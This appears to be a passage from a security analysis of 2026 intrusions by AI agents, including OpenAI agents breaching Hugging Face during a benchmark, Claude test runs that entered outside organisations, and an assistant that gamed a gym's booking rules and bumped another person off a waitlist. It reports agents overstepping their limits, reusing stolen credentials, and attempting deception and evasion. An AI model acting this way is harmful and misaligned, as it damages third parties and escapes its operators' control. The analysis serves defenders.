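One way to judge a method's contribution is to ask whether the attack would have failed without it. By that test, software flaws mattered most for gaining initial access. The cases involving GTG-1002, the 14 companies, the notebook and the online shops all began with flaws in exposed systems, and no published account suggests that the attackers had a working password or a deceived employee they could have used instead.

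At Hugging Face the agents used both credentials and flaws, but they needed the flaws more, because the leaked tokens gave them only an ordinary user's rights.

A credential alone was enough when the agents needed to enter only one person's account. By 28 July, OpenAI (2026) had found that its agents used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the same incident. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read what was in the other two. OpenAI found no wider effect on those services.

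Claude's test runs are harder to classify. Guessing a weak password counts as using a credential, and finding a page with no login check counts as using a flaw, but neither needs much skill. Only two attacks clearly depended on deceiving a person. The Russian-speaking spies succeeded in one, and in the other an agent tried and failed to get its code into an open-source project. Deception may be more common, because investigators can't easily tell whether an agent wrote a phishing email.

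Credentials mattered much more once the attacker was inside. The notebook intruder could not have got beyond one machine without the cloud credentials stored there, and the Mythos 5 agent needed the scanner's credentials to reach the security company's database. The Hugging Face case comes closest to an experiment, because agents took over two workers through the same flaw but only one worker's credentials gave access to the clusters. Different models attacked the two workers, but the permissions on the second worker's credentials limited what its attacker could reach.

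Verizon's much larger set of ordinary breaches has the same pattern. Fixing flaws quickly therefore makes the first entry harder, and limiting what each credential can open reduces the damage when someone gets in anyway.

This test has a weakness, because an agent that finds one route closed usually tries another. Hugging Face's timeline, as reposted by skybrian, describes agents that switched channels when blocked and kept returning to earlier leads. Fixing one flaw might only have delayed them, while narrower credentials would have limited what they could reach however they got in.

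The evidence is incomplete in several cases. CyberCartel's database contained passwords, but it doesn't show whether the group used them to break into a bank's systems or found them after getting in. Investigators have named the South Korean banks' exposed services but haven't published the flaws. Nobody has established what the attackers could have reached from the online shops' hacked websites.

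### Limits on the agents

In 2025 agents couldn't reliably keep a long attack going. The GTG-1002 operators approved every stage and had to check the agent's findings. This limit has weakened more than any other. By autumn 2026 an attacker could write a few lines and leave agents to work on one website for about 23 hours. The best models by then completed AISI's 32-step attack in more than half of their attempts. At Hugging Face the agents worked in short-lived environments that each started from scratch, but they rebuilt their tools and continued.

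Long attacks still usually fail against real targets. The agents that attacked the online shops failed at about eleven sites out of twelve. Using more agents also brings new problems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent reported that another's constant updates were blocking its work and that requests to pause had no effect.

Agents are still noisy, and this has changed much less. In *When the "attacker" is an AI agent*, McKerchar, who writes for the security company Sophos, points out that the Hugging Face attack was noisy and existing alarms caught it. McKerchar thinks stealth is hard to teach a model because few people publish examples of it and training on coding tasks doesn't reward an agent for going unnoticed. Irregular's tests fit this view, since GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at evading defences.

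However, noise helps only an organisation that monitors for it. Two of the organisations that Claude entered had detected nothing when Anthropic contacted them. Even at Hugging Face, the early probes were individually too minor to be passed on to a person, according to SANS, a security training organisation. Attackers can also use agents to develop quieter tools. Sophos found one attacker running a dozen agents to test ways around the security software on company computers. The agents produced nearly 80 modules covering more than 70 techniques in days rather than weeks.

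False beliefs about the target have not clearly become less common. In 2025 Claude claimed to have credentials that did not work. In 2026 Mythos 5 reasoned that a real developer was part of its exercise. OpenAI's agents were wrong about the test itself. Most of them already had the flag they needed when they attacked Hugging Face, but they had read ExploitGym's public rules and thought they also had to use the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not check which flaw they used, so the intrusion did not raise their scores.

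Such mistakes waste an attacker's effort but don't necessarily protect the victim, and they can even add to the damage. SANS reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because scattered benchmark code looked just like malware built to hide an intruder.

Identity checks on new accounts have weakened somewhat. The need for a phone number delayed the Mythos 5 agent on PyPI, but GPT-5.6 Sol later solved four of the puzzles meant to keep programs out. Payment checks have held up better in publicly known cases. No agent is confirmed to have got money past a bank's controls without a person handling part of the theft. Both kinds of check are a much bigger obstacle to an agent acting alone, because a criminal partner can supply a phone number or a money mule's account.

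There is too little evidence on human reviewers to show a trend. One agent's sustained attempt to deceive a maintainer failed after a student looked closely at the code. The trials of AI-written phishing and persuasion are a reason not to rely on that result. Reviewers also have less time for each change as more agents submit code.

### How new are these attacks?

Within about a week of OpenAI's admission, security specialists were disagreeing about whether the Hugging Face attack was new. Wright (2026), in *Rogue AI?*, argued that companies should concentrate on ordinary security, because the agents had relied on familiar methods. McKerchar also found nothing new in the methods, although he thinks the attack settles whether AI can hack. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented, and in its technical report it tells organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous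 human direction (OpenAI, August 2026).

The sceptics are right that the techniques are not new. Template injection, SQL injection, weak passwords and stolen credentials are all much older than language models. The agents found flaws at Hugging Face that nobody had reported, but template injection is a familiar kind of mistake. Hugging Face says that a capable human attacker could have found and used the same weaknesses.

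Even an attack that runs without a person has precedents. Schneier compares the incident with the Morris worm, an experimental program that escaped in 1988 and spread across the early internet through software flaws and guessed passwords. He asks how the two differ and why US prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI under the law they used against the worm's creator, Robert Morris. One technical difference, which doesn't settle who is legally responsible, is that Morris wrote the worm's methods into it in advance, whereas OpenAI's agents chose a target and worked out how to enter it.

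The claim that basic controls would have been enough depends on which controls count as basic. An available fix would have kept the intruder out of the notebook, and login checks would have stopped some of Claude's intrusions. But no fix existed for the flaws at Hugging Face, so a company that only installed updates promptly would still have lost control of its workers. It would also have needed to process strangers' files in isolation and limit what its service credentials could do.

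OpenAI's report says that agents can successfully attack "hardened production environments". But Hugging Face's own list of weaknesses includes overly broad access, long-lived credentials and cloud settings that exposed secrets, so "hardened" overstates how secure its systems were. The attack is better evidence of what agents can do against a large, professionally run service with several ordinary weaknesses than against a system whose owner had removed them.

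Intruders typically have two weeks before anyone detects them, so few need to finish in an hour. An AI agent's speed matters more against a well-monitored company, where the agent has to reach something valuable before anyone responds.

Cost is the stronger argument. Suppose a skilled person needs eight hours to attack one online shop, at $30 an hour, and succeeds at one shop in twelve. Each success would cost $2,880. At the $4.17 per attempt estimated for the autumn campaign, agents with the same success rate would cost about $50 per success. If a thief could make $1,000 from each successful attack, the attacks would be profitable with agents but not with a skilled person. The wage and the eight hours are invented. A person can also attack known flaws very cheaply with an ordinary script, but the script would usually fail on a site that needs several hours of adaptation.

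Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* combines the two positions, saying that the agents invented nothing but that their speed and scale change the economics of an attack. Hugging Face says the scale also made detection harder, because its staff had to find the few successful actions among thousands of failures.

IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes OpenAI's missed warning signs. This is a fair criticism of OpenAI, which saw signs of trouble in May and June, but it doesn't apply to a victim that had no warning.

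The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A control that would have stopped an attack doesn't protect a company that hasn't adopted it, and cheap agents make it worthwhile to search for such companies. A skilled intruder probably would never have found the furniture wholesaler worth a week's work, but an attacker may find it worth spending $50 on an agent.

### Official advice and the speed of fixes

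Governments had reached much the same view before the July attacks. On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, issued a joint warning to business leaders. *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) predicts that the most capable models will transform both attack and defence within months. It recommends five actions that it says are "not new, but are now urgent".

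The actions fit most of the cases fairly well:

| Recommended action | Where it would have helped |
|---|---|
| Disconnect systems that don't need to be exposed | The public control panel in the online shop campaign |
| Install fixes faster | The marimo notebook |
| Replace or isolate systems that no longer receive fixes | No clear example |
| Limit access and strengthen logins | The service credentials at Hugging Face |
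| Prepare for incidents and practise the response | Hugging Face's slow weekend response |

The statement contains little about deception, although strong logins would stop some of it. After its own incident, AISI filled part of this gap by urging organisations to be careful with code from outsiders. It also recommends a free warning service from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that signed the joint statement. AISI also recommends Cyber Essentials, the NCSC's certificate for basic protections, and wants organisations to require it from their suppliers.

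British financial authorities have taken a similar position. The FCA, Bank of England and Treasury's *joint statement on frontier AI models and cyber resilience* refers firms to the NCSC's guidance and tells them to be able to recover quickly from disruption. It says it is not meant to introduce new expectations.

OpenAI goes further than the agencies in two respects. It advises companies to have several independent controls for each risk, so that an agent has to defeat all of them, and to use their own AI agents to attack their systems continuously. Continuous attacks are useful because a secure system can become insecure when people change its settings. OpenAI sells such agents, so it has a commercial interest in this second suggestion.

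Faster fixing is the hardest of these recommendations to follow. Verizon found that organisations fixed 26% of known exploited flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, but SecurityWeek adds that the median organisation had 50% more of them to fix. Organisations were therefore probably not doing less work. At those rates, an organisation that faced 100 such flaws in 2024 and 150 in 2025 would have fixed 38 the first year and 39 the second, but the number left open would have risen from 62 to 111. This calculation is rough, because the 50% applies to the median organisation and the other percentages may not.

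More reports of flaws won't help much if nobody has time to deal with them. *Security Stagflation*, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, describes backlogs that have forced some programmes for receiving such reports to close, including cURL's, a widely used tool for transferring data. Agents that find flaws for defenders could therefore add to these backlogs unless they also help to write, test and install the fixes.

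Software flaws have overtaken stolen credentials as the most common first step in a breach for the first time in the 19 years of Verizon's report, according to Help Net Security. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that Verizon's researchers blame this more on slow patching than on AI, but expect new models to make the problem worse.

Several of the attacks in the table would have succeeded even against a company that installed every security update on the day it came out. Security updates don't replace weak passwords, revoke published tokens, or add a missing login check to an application the company wrote itself.

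### Which attacks become public

The known cases are a poor sample of all attacks by agents. Many come from AI developers and testers, who keep detailed records of what their agents do. They had also switched off safeguards, so their cases are weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would attack a stranger. Other developers may have had similar incidents and never looked for them, since Anthropic began its own search only after OpenAI's announcement.

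Claims that an attack was the first of its kind depend heavily on who has looked for earlier ones. Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 has the word "first" in its title. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* describes the notebook intrusion as apparently the first real case of an agent directing the later stages of an attack. SANS reports a claim that the Hugging Face attack was the first publicly documented attack that was fully autonomous. Yet Claude had entered an outside organisation's machine in January, six months before the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic found out only when it searched its records afterwards.

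Companies that sell security products supply much of the remaining evidence. They have skills and data that few others have, but they also have an incentive to find AI in an intrusion and to describe it as alarming. The most useful reports include details that outsiders can check, such as Sysdig's timeline or the attacker's own records in the OALABS report. A count of targets with no named victims, like Straiker's, deserves less weight. AI developers also control what outsiders see. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the independent review to events between 7 and 13 July.

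Careless criminals are also easier to find, so the published cases could easily give a misleading picture of who uses agents. Suppose, using invented rates, that investigators notice half of all careless attackers but only one in 100 careful ones. If they publish ten careless cases and one careful one, the true numbers would be about 20 careless attackers and 100 careful ones.

The victims may be unusual as well. Willison (2026) quotes the commentator Martin Alderson's point that Hugging Face runs untrusted models and code through an enormous number of interfaces, which gives intruders many more openings than they would have at most companies. But Hugging Face also had AI tools for detecting and investigating the attack. A smaller company might be harder to break into but take much longer to notice an intrusion.

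Failures are mostly missing too, so success rates are hard to estimate. The few campaigns with a known number of targets had confirmed success rates of about 3%, about 8% and at most 17%, but success did not mean the same thing in all of them.

Minor incidents in ordinary use probably attract even less attention. *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) describes a man who asked his AI assistant to book a gym class in August. The assistant booked classes several weeks further ahead than the gym was supposed to allow, removed another person from a waiting list and moved its user up. Nobody had set the assistant a hacking exercise, and a gym is unlikely to investigate such an incident in detail.
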